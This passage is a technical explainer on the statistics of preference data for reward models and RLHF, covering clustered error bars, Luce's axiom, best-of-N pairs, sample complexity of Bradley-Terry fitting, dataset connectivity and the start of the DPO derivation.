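| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 1,672 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 | 1,962 |

With 10,000 labels from 40 judges, a naive 95% interval around the 60% would extend about one percentage point either side, while the correct one would extend about 2.3 points. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 40 judges would barely narrow the correct interval, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether those judges are typical. The effective sample size cannot exceed $40/0.02=2{,}000$.

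The data are also grouped by prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 responses. Only four prompts produced a flagged response, and for one of them the problem affected about half of the samples. Because the failures cluster by prompt, the 1,640 responses provide much less evidence than 1,640 independent trials would.

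Analysts can correct the error bars without knowing the correlation in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate it from the data:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, and $D_c$ is the sum of group $c$'s deviations from the overall mean. If observations in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the error bar widens. But the correction needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have a real rate of 8% to 12%. InstructGPT's pool of about 40 contractors is slightly below the minimum of 50.

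Reusing responses creates a further dependence, even if the labels are independent once the scores are known. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) notes that two pairs that share an item (here, a response) also share its features, so they are not independent draws from the population of pairs. Some earlier guarantees about learning from comparisons therefore held only if each item appeared in a single pair. The paper proves a guarantee that allows reuse but assumes that item features follow a normal distribution.

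### Near-duplicates and Luce's axiom

In 1959 Luce derived the Bradley-Terry rule from the axiom that the ratio of two options' chances of being chosen stays the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the shares should become 50% car, 25% red bus and 25% blue bus. But under the axiom, car and red bus must remain equally popular, and the two buses are equally popular too, so each option would get a third of the commuters.

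Nearly every response has a paraphrase, so near-duplicates like the blue bus are common in language. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes the example of a question about someone's favourite pet, with the answers "dog", "cat" and "feline".

| Options | Luce's axiom | Half dog lovers, half cat lovers |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| dog, feline | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
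| cat, feline | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| dog, cat, feline | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 25%, 25% |

The two columns differ only in the last row, so no number of pairwise labels could distinguish them. The axiom concerns how the odds between two responses behave when a third is added, and pairwise comparisons never include a third. Pairwise data can refute the axiom, because it implies additivity, which the triangle test can reject. But data that pass the triangle test, as these do, are not evidence that the axiom holds.

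The axiom matters when judges pick a favourite from three or more responses. In a thought experiment by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another. Each judge chooses from two messages of the popular kind and one of the other kind. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the three messages receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the votes. A model that assumes the axiom gives the minority's message the highest score, ahead by $\ln(4/3)\approx 0.29$. If judges had seen one message of each kind, the popular kind would have led by $\ln(3/2)\approx 0.41$.

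In general, the fitted model gives a kind of message the higher score only if judges choose it more often than a random pick from the mixed sets would. Suppose 80% of the sampled messages are of the popular kind. To get the higher score, that kind needs more than 50% support with pairs, more than 60% with three messages per set, and more than 66% with four. The threshold approaches 80% as the sets grow. Therefore, when a language model already writes mostly popular responses, the reward model is less likely to give them the higher score.

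Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be concise and GPT-4's more informative. Simulated judges, who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise, chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs of answers predicted about 70% of choices correctly on test pairs. Another, trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, predicted fewer than half correctly and tended to prefer GPT-3.5. In those sets, the judges still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but this was less than the 75% expected from random picks. The experiment used one prompt and no human judges, so it confirms how the failure arises but not how common it is.

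Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might help, but in their thought experiment it would work only if judges ranked all the responses. If 100 judges name only a favourite, 60 of them each record one win for one of the two popular messages over the unpopular one. The other 40 each record two wins for the unpopular message, which still leads by 80 wins to 60. Full rankings give the popular messages 120 wins to 80, which is the correct 60% share. InstructGPT's method of splitting full rankings into pairs avoids this failure but loses a little efficiency.

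Some training methods fail even on pairs because they use the log-probability of a response under the policy as its score. Xu and colleagues analyse two, inclusive learning and SLiC. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible phrasings, and 40% prefer one with 100. Inclusive learning trains the policy to make each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. The policy then expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Longer messages usually have more possible phrasings, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long responses.

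### Where the two responses come from

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't require the two responses in a pair to be independent draws. The results of Zhu and colleagues hold when the responses to a prompt come from any joint distribution. Independence matters for interpreting the scores when the model is false, because the match between scores and average win rates depends on it. Identity preference optimization also relies on independent draws.

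Developers often choose pairs in other ways, for instance by always comparing a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Win rates then can't be compared directly, because the answers faced opponents of different quality. A weak model's answer that wins 45% of its comparisons against strong opponents may well be better than a strong model's answer that wins 55% against weak ones.

Even with independent draws, near-duplicate responses can change the scores by changing which responses each one is compared with. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of judge, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original pairs gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those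 about art scored highest. If a single Bradley-Terry model had described all the judges, the copies would have made no difference to the scores, given enough data.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by the share of possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its near-copy then split one weight, and the average scores in the Paris test barely changed. The developer has to decide what counts as close and which responses are possible. Procaccia and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

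### When the preferred response says nothing about the rejected one

The last kind of independence concerns the finished dataset, after labelling. It is the condition that makes data fit the Bradley-Terry model by construction: preferred responses to a prompt come from a distribution $p_+$ and rejected ones, separately, from $p_-$. The proof by Pukdee and colleagues compares how often two responses $y$ and $y'$ appear in each order. The dataset contains "$y$ preferred to $y'$" with probability $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$ and the reverse with probability $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$, so the odds in favour of $y$ are

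$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}=\frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

Taking logarithms gives a difference between two terms, one for each response, so each response's score is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. A response three times as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones has a score of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$.

The converse guarantees only that, for any Bradley-Terry preferences, some distribution of pairs yields the same preferences and makes the preferred and rejected responses independent. A given dataset need not come from that distribution, so its preferred and rejected responses can be dependent even when Bradley-Terry holds. Suppose a model writes excellent, average and poor responses equally often, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A developer draws two responses at random, and a judge labels them exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. When the preferred response is excellent, the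 rejected one is poor 42% of the time. That rises to 56% when the preferred response is also poor, because a poor response rarely beats a better one.

A different dataset would give the same preferences with full independence. To build it, the developer would draw the rejected response evenly from the three quality levels and draw the preferred response separately, with a 67% chance of excellent, 24% of average and 9% of poor. Ordinary labelled pairs therefore don't need this independence, and its absence doesn't prove that Bradley-Terry fails.

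Pairs made by editing are a more serious case, because the rejected response nearly determines the preferred one. The argument above no longer guarantees that some set of scores fits, and even if one does, the ratio $p_+/p_-$ need not give the right score. An edited pair also tests only what the editor changed. If one edit adds detail, a second adds warmth and a third cuts length, judges may prefer each version to the one before it, even when the third edit restores the original text. No set of scores can represent this cycle. Pukdee and colleagues treat such strong dependence as a warning sign. They suggest standard statistical tests for it in simple settings, but expect testing to be difficult for text.

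### Best-of-N pairs

Many developers now build pairs by sampling $N$ responses from a language model and taking the best as the preferred one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always identifies the best response. The result depends on where the rejected response comes from. In the table, $F$ is the share of the language model's responses that are no better than the one being scored.

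| Rejected response | Exactly Bradley-Terry? | Learned score, up to a constant | True ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw from the model | Yes | $(N-1)\log F$ | Preserved |
| The worst of a fresh set of $N$ | Yes | $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$ | Preserved |
| A random one of the other $N-1$ | No | Approaches the first row as $N$ grows | Approximately preserved for large $N$ |
| The worst of the same $N$ | No | Approaches the second row as $N$ grows | Approximately preserved for large $N$ |

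The first two schemes satisfy preferred-rejected independence, so the score is again $\log(p_+/p_-)$. A response the model writes with small probability $p$ is the best of $N$ with probability about $NpF^{N-1}$. Dividing this by $p$, the probability that the response is the fresh draw, and taking the logarithm gives $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant.

The last two schemes, which developers use, draw both responses from the same set. The better response then wins every time, so scores fitted without constraints would move apart without limit, and the result depends on the network. Pukdee and colleagues prove that for networks with bounded scores, the difference from the independent schemes shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the set.

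Even the schemes that preserve the ranking discard the sizes of the true differences, because the scores depend only on a response's percentile. With $N=4$ and a fresh draw as the rejected response, a median response scores 4.8 above one at the 10th percentile, but a response at the 99th percentile scores only 0.3 above one at the 90th. If the rejected response is the worst of a fresh set, these gaps become 6.6 and 7.2. Best-of-$n$ sampling would select the same responses with either reward model, but under a KL penalty the one trained with worst-of-set rejections would push the policy much harder towards the very best responses. Raising $N$ from 4 to 16 multiplies every gap by five, which has the same effect in stage two as dividing $\beta$ by five.

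Larger gaps between the two responses are easier to learn from few pairs. But as $N$ grows, the preferred response is nearly always one of the very best, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. In simulations with a fresh draw as the rejected response, large $N$ gave better accuracy on small datasets. From 8,192 pairs upwards, $N=2$ did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$.

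Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with another reward model as the judge. Large $N$ again helped when pairs were few. With more pairs, small $N$ matched it but never did better. A dataset of 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, although it required twice as many generated responses. Using the worst response as the rejected one worked better than using a random one on small datasets, and about equally well on large ones.

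They conclude that developers should use a large $N$ when human labels are scarce. That advice depends on how many comparisons a judge needs to find the best response. The paper gives an upper limit of $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons, or four for $N=16$, but this is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $N-1$ comparisons, or 15. The 2,048 pairs would then take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with $N=2$. A large $N$ saves labelling effort only if judges can pick out the best of many responses at a glance, which is more realistic for images than for essays.

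## How many comparisons are needed

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of observations a method needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For preference data, this number depends on whether the developer wants the right order of responses, accurate scores, or a policy that picks good responses. For the same pair of responses, one goal can require a hundred times as many labels as another. The counts below are for independent labels, so more would be needed from a small pool of judges.

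### One pair of responses

Suppose independent judges compare the same two responses and the majority decides. If each judge picks the better response with probability $p$, the majority is right 95% of the time once the number of labels $m$ reaches about

$$m\approx 2.71\,\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

At a score gap of 1, $p$ is 0.73 and the formula gives 10 labels (11 in practice, to avoid ties). At a gap of 0.1, $p$ is 0.525 and the formula gives about 1,080. For small gaps the formula simplifies to $10.8/\text{gap}^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed.

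The last column of the table is for measuring the gap, and it comes from the standard error of an estimated log-odds, which is about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$.

| Score gap | Judges who pick the better response | Labels for the right order, 95% of the time | Labels to measure the gap to within 0.1, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 | 1,540 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 1,950 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 8,500 |
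| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 57,800 |

When the gap between two responses' scores is large, a few comparisons are enough to show which response is preferred, but measuring the gap takes many more. Nearly every label favors the higher-scoring response, and only the rare labels that favor the other one help to distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

A policy can still be good if some responses are ranked in the wrong order, since picking the worse of two responses lowers the score only by the gap between them. The majority of 11 labels favors the worse response 5% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 43% of the time when it is 0.1. The average loss is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.048 and 0.043 points.

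This reasoning fails if the votes are close because judges overlooked something important. In Xing's attention model, the judges' log-odds equal the true gap $\Delta$ multiplied by their attention $a$. Xing proves that any method that identifies the better response with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ needs

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{a^2\Delta^2}$$

labels. The proof compares two worlds, one in which the gap is $+\Delta$ and one in which it is $-\Delta$. The KL divergence between the distributions of a single label in the two worlds is at most $(a\Delta)^2/2$, and $m$ independent labels have $m$ times the divergence of one. Telling the worlds apart with error rate $\alpha$ takes a total divergence of at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2$, and dividing gives the bound.

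For a true gap of 1 and $\alpha=0.05$, the lower bound is 4 labels at full attention and 324 at an attention of 0.1. In the second case, the number actually needed is 1,080, about three times the bound, because that is how many a majority vote takes and no method does better here. Xing also proves a version of the bound for choosing among many candidate reward functions. It holds even if the developer picks each comparison based on earlier answers, so clever selection of pairs can't make up for judges who don't notice the difference.

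### When finite scores exist

For a fixed list of $n > 2$ items, such as chess players or language models, the labels have to determine a separate score for each item. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford found the exact condition under which maximum likelihood gives finite scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states this condition using a graph with an arrow from one item to another whenever the first has beaten the second at least once. Finite scores exist, and are unique up to the usual constant, if and only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other.

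The condition can fail in two ways. If judges never compared anything in one group with anything in another, the comparison graph is disconnected, and adding 100 to every score in one group does not change any prediction about the data. The condition also fails if judges did compare items across the two groups but one group won every time. Raising that group's scores then always improves the fit, so the estimated gap grows without limit. A connected graph is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show that some estimated win probabilities equal exactly 0 or 1 in the second case, and they give a graph procedure for analysing such data.

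Large gaps make the second failure likely. At a gap of 5, the weaker item wins about once in 150 comparisons, so after 100 comparisons there is a 51% chance that it hasn't won any.

Preference datasets almost always fail Ford's condition. If a pair has only one label, the winner has never lost, and the same is true of the top response when a judge ranks all nine responses to a prompt. A reward model's scores stay finite because the same parameters are used to score every response, and because developers limit training or penalise large scores. The size of the gap between two fitted scores therefore depends partly on those choices.

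### The benchmark of n log n

Researchers usually quote $n\log n$ random comparisons as the requirement for a list of $n$ items. The logarithm arises because the comparisons must connect all the items, so every item has to appear at least once. Each comparison involves two items, so after $m$ random comparisons the chance that a given item hasn't appeared is about $e^{-2m/n}$. The expected number of missing items, $n e^{-2m/n}$, drops below one only when $m$ exceeds $\frac{n}{2}\ln n$. For 1,000 items, that is about 3,450 comparisons. With fewer, at least one item has probably not been compared with any other. Kadıoğlu and colleagues survey several earlier methods that learn the scores from about $n\log n$ comparisons, sometimes with extra logarithmic factors.

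These results generally assume a limit on how far apart the scores can be. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit and requires accurate predictions of which item wins in every subset of the list. It proves that on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons are enough if each comparison can depend on earlier results. If the developer must choose all the pairs in advance, at least $n^2\log n$ are needed, roughly a thousand times as many for 1,000 items.

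The proof of the higher figure uses a list of closely matched pairs, each far stronger than the one before. Only the order within each pair is uncertain, but a schedule fixed in advance has to include every possible pairing because nobody knows which items are matched. An adaptive method first sorts the items roughly and then concentrates its comparisons on close neighbours.

Sun and colleagues use the $n\log n$ benchmark to show how sparse reward-model data are. A dataset of 33,000 pairs has 66,000 responses, for which $\frac{n}{2}\ln n$ is about 366,000 comparisons. However, the benchmark treats all the responses as one list, and a reward model doesn't have to rank a poem against a piece of code. Within each prompt, a single label connects the two responses. The dataset instead lacks repeated labels, because ordering two responses correctly at a gap of 1 takes 11 labels and each pair has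 only one.

### How the schedule affects the error

Two schedules with the same number of comparisons can give very different errors. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measure the quality of a schedule with a matrix called the graph Laplacian. If $e_i$ is the list of $n$ numbers with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and comparison $k$ is between items $i_k$ and $j_k$, the matrix is

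$$L=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}(e_{i_k}-e_{j_k})(e_{i_k}-e_{j_k})^{\top}.$$

For any set of scores $v$, the quantity $v^{\top}Lv$ is the average squared gap between the items that judges compared. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always zero, because equal scores have no gaps. The second smallest, $\lambda_2$, is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and it is small when two parts of the graph have few links between them. Shah and colleagues prove that the expected total squared error of the maximum-likelihood scores is at most

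$$C\,\frac{n}{\lambda_2\,m},$$

where $C$ depends on the range of the scores. They also prove that no schedule can do better than order $n^2/m$.

The table applies this to 100 evenly matched items and 10,000 comparisons. The last column gives the largest standard error of the score gap between any two items under the schedule.

| Schedule | Total squared error, from Shah and colleagues | Standard error, worst pair |
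|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | $n^2/m$ | 0.20 |
| Everyone meets one central item | $n^2/m$ | 0.28 |
| Two separate leagues joined by one pairing | between $n^3/m$ and $n^4/m$ | 1.03 |
| A chain in which each item meets only its neighbours | between $n^3/m$ and $n^4/m$ | 1.98 |

Each link in the chain has a standard error of only 0.20, but the gap between the two ends is the sum of 99 links, and their errors add up to an uncertainty of about 340 Elo points. Simulations by Shah and colleagues agreed with the theory, with the lowest errors for the first two schedules and the highest for the other two. A developer can get the best rate without comparing every pair. A sparse graph with a few links per item works as well, up to a constant factor, provided that no part of it is poorly connected to the rest.

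### Scores computed from features

A reward model computes scores from text, which changes what the labels have to determine. Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and the score is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. Training has to find the $d$ weights in $\theta$. If the true scores have this form and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

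$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,m}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_\Sigma$ | Typical error in the score gap, over the pairs that judges compared |
| $\Sigma$ | Average of $zz^{\top}$, where $z$ is the difference between two compared responses' features |
| $m$ | Number of comparisons |
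| $d$ | Number of features |
| $\delta$ | Allowed chance that the bound fails |
| $L$, $B$ | Largest allowed lengths of a feature list and of the weights, so no score exceeds $LB$ |
| $\gamma$ | The value of $p(1-p)$ at a score gap of $LB$ |
| $C$ | A fixed constant |

This form of the bound assumes that the comparisons vary in every direction the features can take; otherwise it needs an extra regularisation term. The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses. Ten times as many prompts with one pair each give ten times as many observations of the same $d$ weights. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the error.

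Kadıoğlu and colleagues estimate only the direction of $\theta$, and they do so without knowing the link function. The direction is enough to order the responses but not to measure how much better one is than another. They prove that about $dN\log^3 N/\epsilon^2$ comparisons are enough for an error of $\epsilon$ when pairs are drawn at random from $N$ items. This count grows with $N$, unlike that of Zhu and colleagues, but it may be far higher than necessary.

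Accurate scores on the compared pairs don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that picks the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. The loss comes from responses that appear in very few comparisons. If a type of response appears in only one comparison and wins by luck, its score can be far too high, and a policy that maximizes the score will then pick it.

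The remedy Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism, which ranks each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. The loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ times a coverage term, which measures how well the comparisons represent the features of the best responses. They see this as a theoretical reason for penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point, such as the KL penalty.

### Why the range of scores matters so much

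The factor $1/\gamma^2$ in the bound grows rapidly with $LB$. It is 26 when $LB$ is 1, about 490 when it is 3 and about 22,600 when it is 5. As with a single pair, this is because the information a label gives about a gap is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks exponentially as the gap grows and judges approach unanimity. The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes every comparison is as one-sided as the model allows. A dataset of mostly close pairs would need far fewer comparisons than the bound implies.

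The same factor appears in bounds for online training, where judges keep labelling new responses as the policy changes. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives the first algorithm without it, disproving a conjecture that it might be unavoidable. The paper argues that better proofs could not have removed the factor for earlier algorithms, because the weakness was in the algorithms themselves.

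*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a simpler online method that always follows its current best estimate, with no deliberate exploration. Its total loss over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. However, the bound contains a factor of $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000.

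Chierichetti and colleagues avoid a limit on the range of scores in another way, by measuring errors in choice probabilities instead. If one item wins 99.99% of the time, it doesn't matter for their purpose whether the gap in scores is 9 or 12. All of these results assume that the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to larger sets, is true. They also need judges who are available throughout, so they don't help a developer who has only a fixed dataset.

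### Linking prompts that share no comparisons

In a typical preference dataset, each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, but the reward model learns from all the comparisons together because it uses the same weights for every prompt. If the pairs about cooking differ only in length and the pairs about law differ only in accuracy, the cooking labels determine the weight on length and the legal labels determine the weight on accuracy. The model can then compare two legal answers when one is longer but less accurate than the other, although nobody has judged such a pair.

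A length weight learned from cooking comparisons can score legal answers correctly only if length matters as much in law as in cooking. If judges like long recipes but dislike long legal answers, the shared weight is wrong for law, and more cooking labels won't correct it. The comparisons must also include pairs in which the longer answer isn't the more accurate one. Otherwise, no number of labels is enough to determine whether judges prefer length or accuracy.

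Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a measure called connectivity, which works for any family of score functions:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{average squared difference between the gaps of } f \text{ and } g \text{ on compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the test responses}}.$$

Connectivity is low if two score functions can nearly agree on every compared pair but still disagree widely on the responses that matter. When each item has its own score, connectivity is equivalent to $\lambda_2$ of the Laplacian. When scores are weighted sums of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

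Their main bound combines connectivity with the margin, the size of the true score gap $\Delta$ between two responses. An estimate puts two responses in the wrong order only if its error is larger than the margin. For any threshold $k>0$, the share of test pairs in the right order is therefore at least

$$P(|\Delta|\ge k)\;-\;\frac{D\cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

where $D$ is a constant and $\text{Comp}$ measures the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the data grow. The first term is the share of pairs with a comfortable margin, and the second limits how often the estimation error exceeds it. The bound assumes that the true score function belongs to the family.

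In simulations, spreading the true scores out evenly without changing their order improved accuracy, mostly when data were scarce. Making the rejected responses extremely poor or extremely good lowered connectivity and accuracy. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

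### A test on four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on prompts and responses from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
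| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better results than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins, which is consistent with its much higher connectivity to the test data. Those two datasets focus on safety, while the test prompts are general requests. UltraFeedback, which has large margins and fairly high connectivity, gave the best results.

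Four datasets are too few to establish a general law, and they also differ in who labelled them and how. UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. PKU-SafeRLHF had only a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but was no less accurate. The result is still a useful warning against looking only at margins, because a developer who did so would have ranked SHP last.

### Quantity, quality and pairing

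Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss also converges to the true scores, up to a constant. They assume that the model is true, that the score is a smooth function of fixed features and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in the predicted preferences shrinks as

$$m^{-q/(q+d)},$$

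where $d$ is the number of features and $q$ is larger when the scores vary smoothly and near-unanimous pairs are rare. This is reassuring in principle, but the rate is extremely slow in high dimensions. With $q=4$ and 20 features, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With 100 features it takes 67 million times as many, and language models typically supply thousands. If reward models learn from tens of thousands of pairs, it must be because human preferences depend on the features in a much simpler way than the theorem allows for.

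A corollary converts errors in probability into errors in score gaps by dividing by roughly $p(1-p)$. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses whose scores are fairly close, while Pukdee and colleagues recommend large margins. Their advice differs because Sun and colleagues aim to measure score gaps, for which close pairs are better, while Pukdee and colleagues aim to put responses in order, which is easier when their scores are far apart.

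Sun and colleagues also ran more than 12,000 experiments comparing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier, which learns to label each response separately as a winner or a loser and uses its log-odds as the score. The experiments used six language models and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models, with added noise, served as the judges. To measure success, the researchers generated 500 responses to a prompt, had the trained model pick one, and scored that response with the judge's own reward model.

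In experiments with 5,000 to 40,000 labels, the classifiers did better than the Bradley-Terry models at every size and improved more consistently as labels were added. When the share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%, the Bradley-Terry models did better below 10%, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common. Since human judges often disagree on a quarter of pairs, the noisier settings are probably more realistic.

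Reward models learned substantially more from comparisons between responses to different prompts than from the usual comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Scores vary between prompts as well as within them, so responses to different prompts are further apart in score on average, and the simulated judges make fewer mistakes. The benefit was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses.

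Comparing responses to different prompts was easier in the simulation than it would be for people. The simulation's judge was a reward model, which gives every response a number, so it could always rank a poem against a piece of code. Human judges may have no stable preference between the two. The zero point of the reward model's scores for each prompt is also arbitrary, yet it affects which response ranks higher. The same reward model also did the final scoring.

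### Ratings or pairs

A developer who has numerical ratings can either predict them directly or train on the differences between them. Shah and colleagues found that, as data accumulate, error shrinks at the same rate for comparisons as for ratings. Apart from a constant factor, the better format is therefore the one with less noise per judgment.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study the case where the ratings already exist. They assume that a response's average rating is a learnable score plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. For example, some prompts may get high ratings whatever the response. Pointwise training predicts each rating, so it has to handle the offsets. Pairwise training predicts the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

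For models that use a weighted sum of features, Lee and colleagues prove that neither method is always better. Pairwise training removes the bias caused by the offsets, but it also discards any information from comparing absolute ratings across prompts. In an artificial task without offsets, pointwise training did better when few prompts had responses of clearly different value. When offsets were added and increased, pairwise training overtook it.

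A similar trade-off appeared in an experiment with real text, which used 1,000 prompts and linear models trained on ratings from three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, pairwise training had a clearly smaller shortfall from the best available response for all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the shortfall by 10% to 24%.

The analysis uses squared error on numerical differences. Whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss is an open question, and a vote gives less information than the difference between two ratings. Extra responses also can't replace extra prompts, since they show little about the scores on prompts outside the dataset.

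### What more data can't fix

Some of these guarantees don't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. A majority vote on one pair needs only independent judges who are more likely than not to choose the better response. Ford's condition depends only on the recorded results, so it shows whether finite scores exist even if the scores describe the judges badly. Zhu and colleagues' bounds and Sun and colleagues' convergence result do assume the model. Shah and colleagues allow other link functions, but the link must be known and each item must have a single score.

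When no set of scores exactly fits the judges' preferences, more labels reduce the estimation error but not the misfit between the true preferences and the best available scores. Pukdee and colleagues extend their error bound to this case.

In the example with true preferences of 70%, 70% and 75%, the model's best fit is wrong by about 4 percentage points on each pair. With about 130 labels, a pair's observed vote share has a standard error of the same size. Beyond that point, using the vote shares directly improves predictions for these pairs more than collecting more labels for the same model.

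Extra data can make a wrong ranking more likely. In Xing's three-response example, 60% of judges prefer A to B, but the best fit puts B ahead of A. With 300 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, the fit ranks B above A about 77% of the time, and with 3,000 it does so about 99% of the time. A majority vote among 100 judges who compare A with B gives the right order 98% of the time.

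## Direct preference optimization: what it removes and what it keeps

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with no reward model, but its loss is still the Bradley-Terry loss, with the score written in a different form. Given unrestricted policies and finite scores, DPO arrives at the same policy as fitting a reward model and then maximising the reward. It therefore makes the same errors when no set of scores fits the judges' preferences.

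### The derivation in four steps

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the stage-two objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. The first step is to solve it exactly. For one prompt, multiply each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and call the result $v(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The objective then equals

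$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log v(y)\big].$$

The values $v(y)$ aren't a probability distribution, because they don't sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y v(y)$, turns them into one. Call that distribution $\pi^*$. The objective is then $-\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

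$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The second step rearranges this equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

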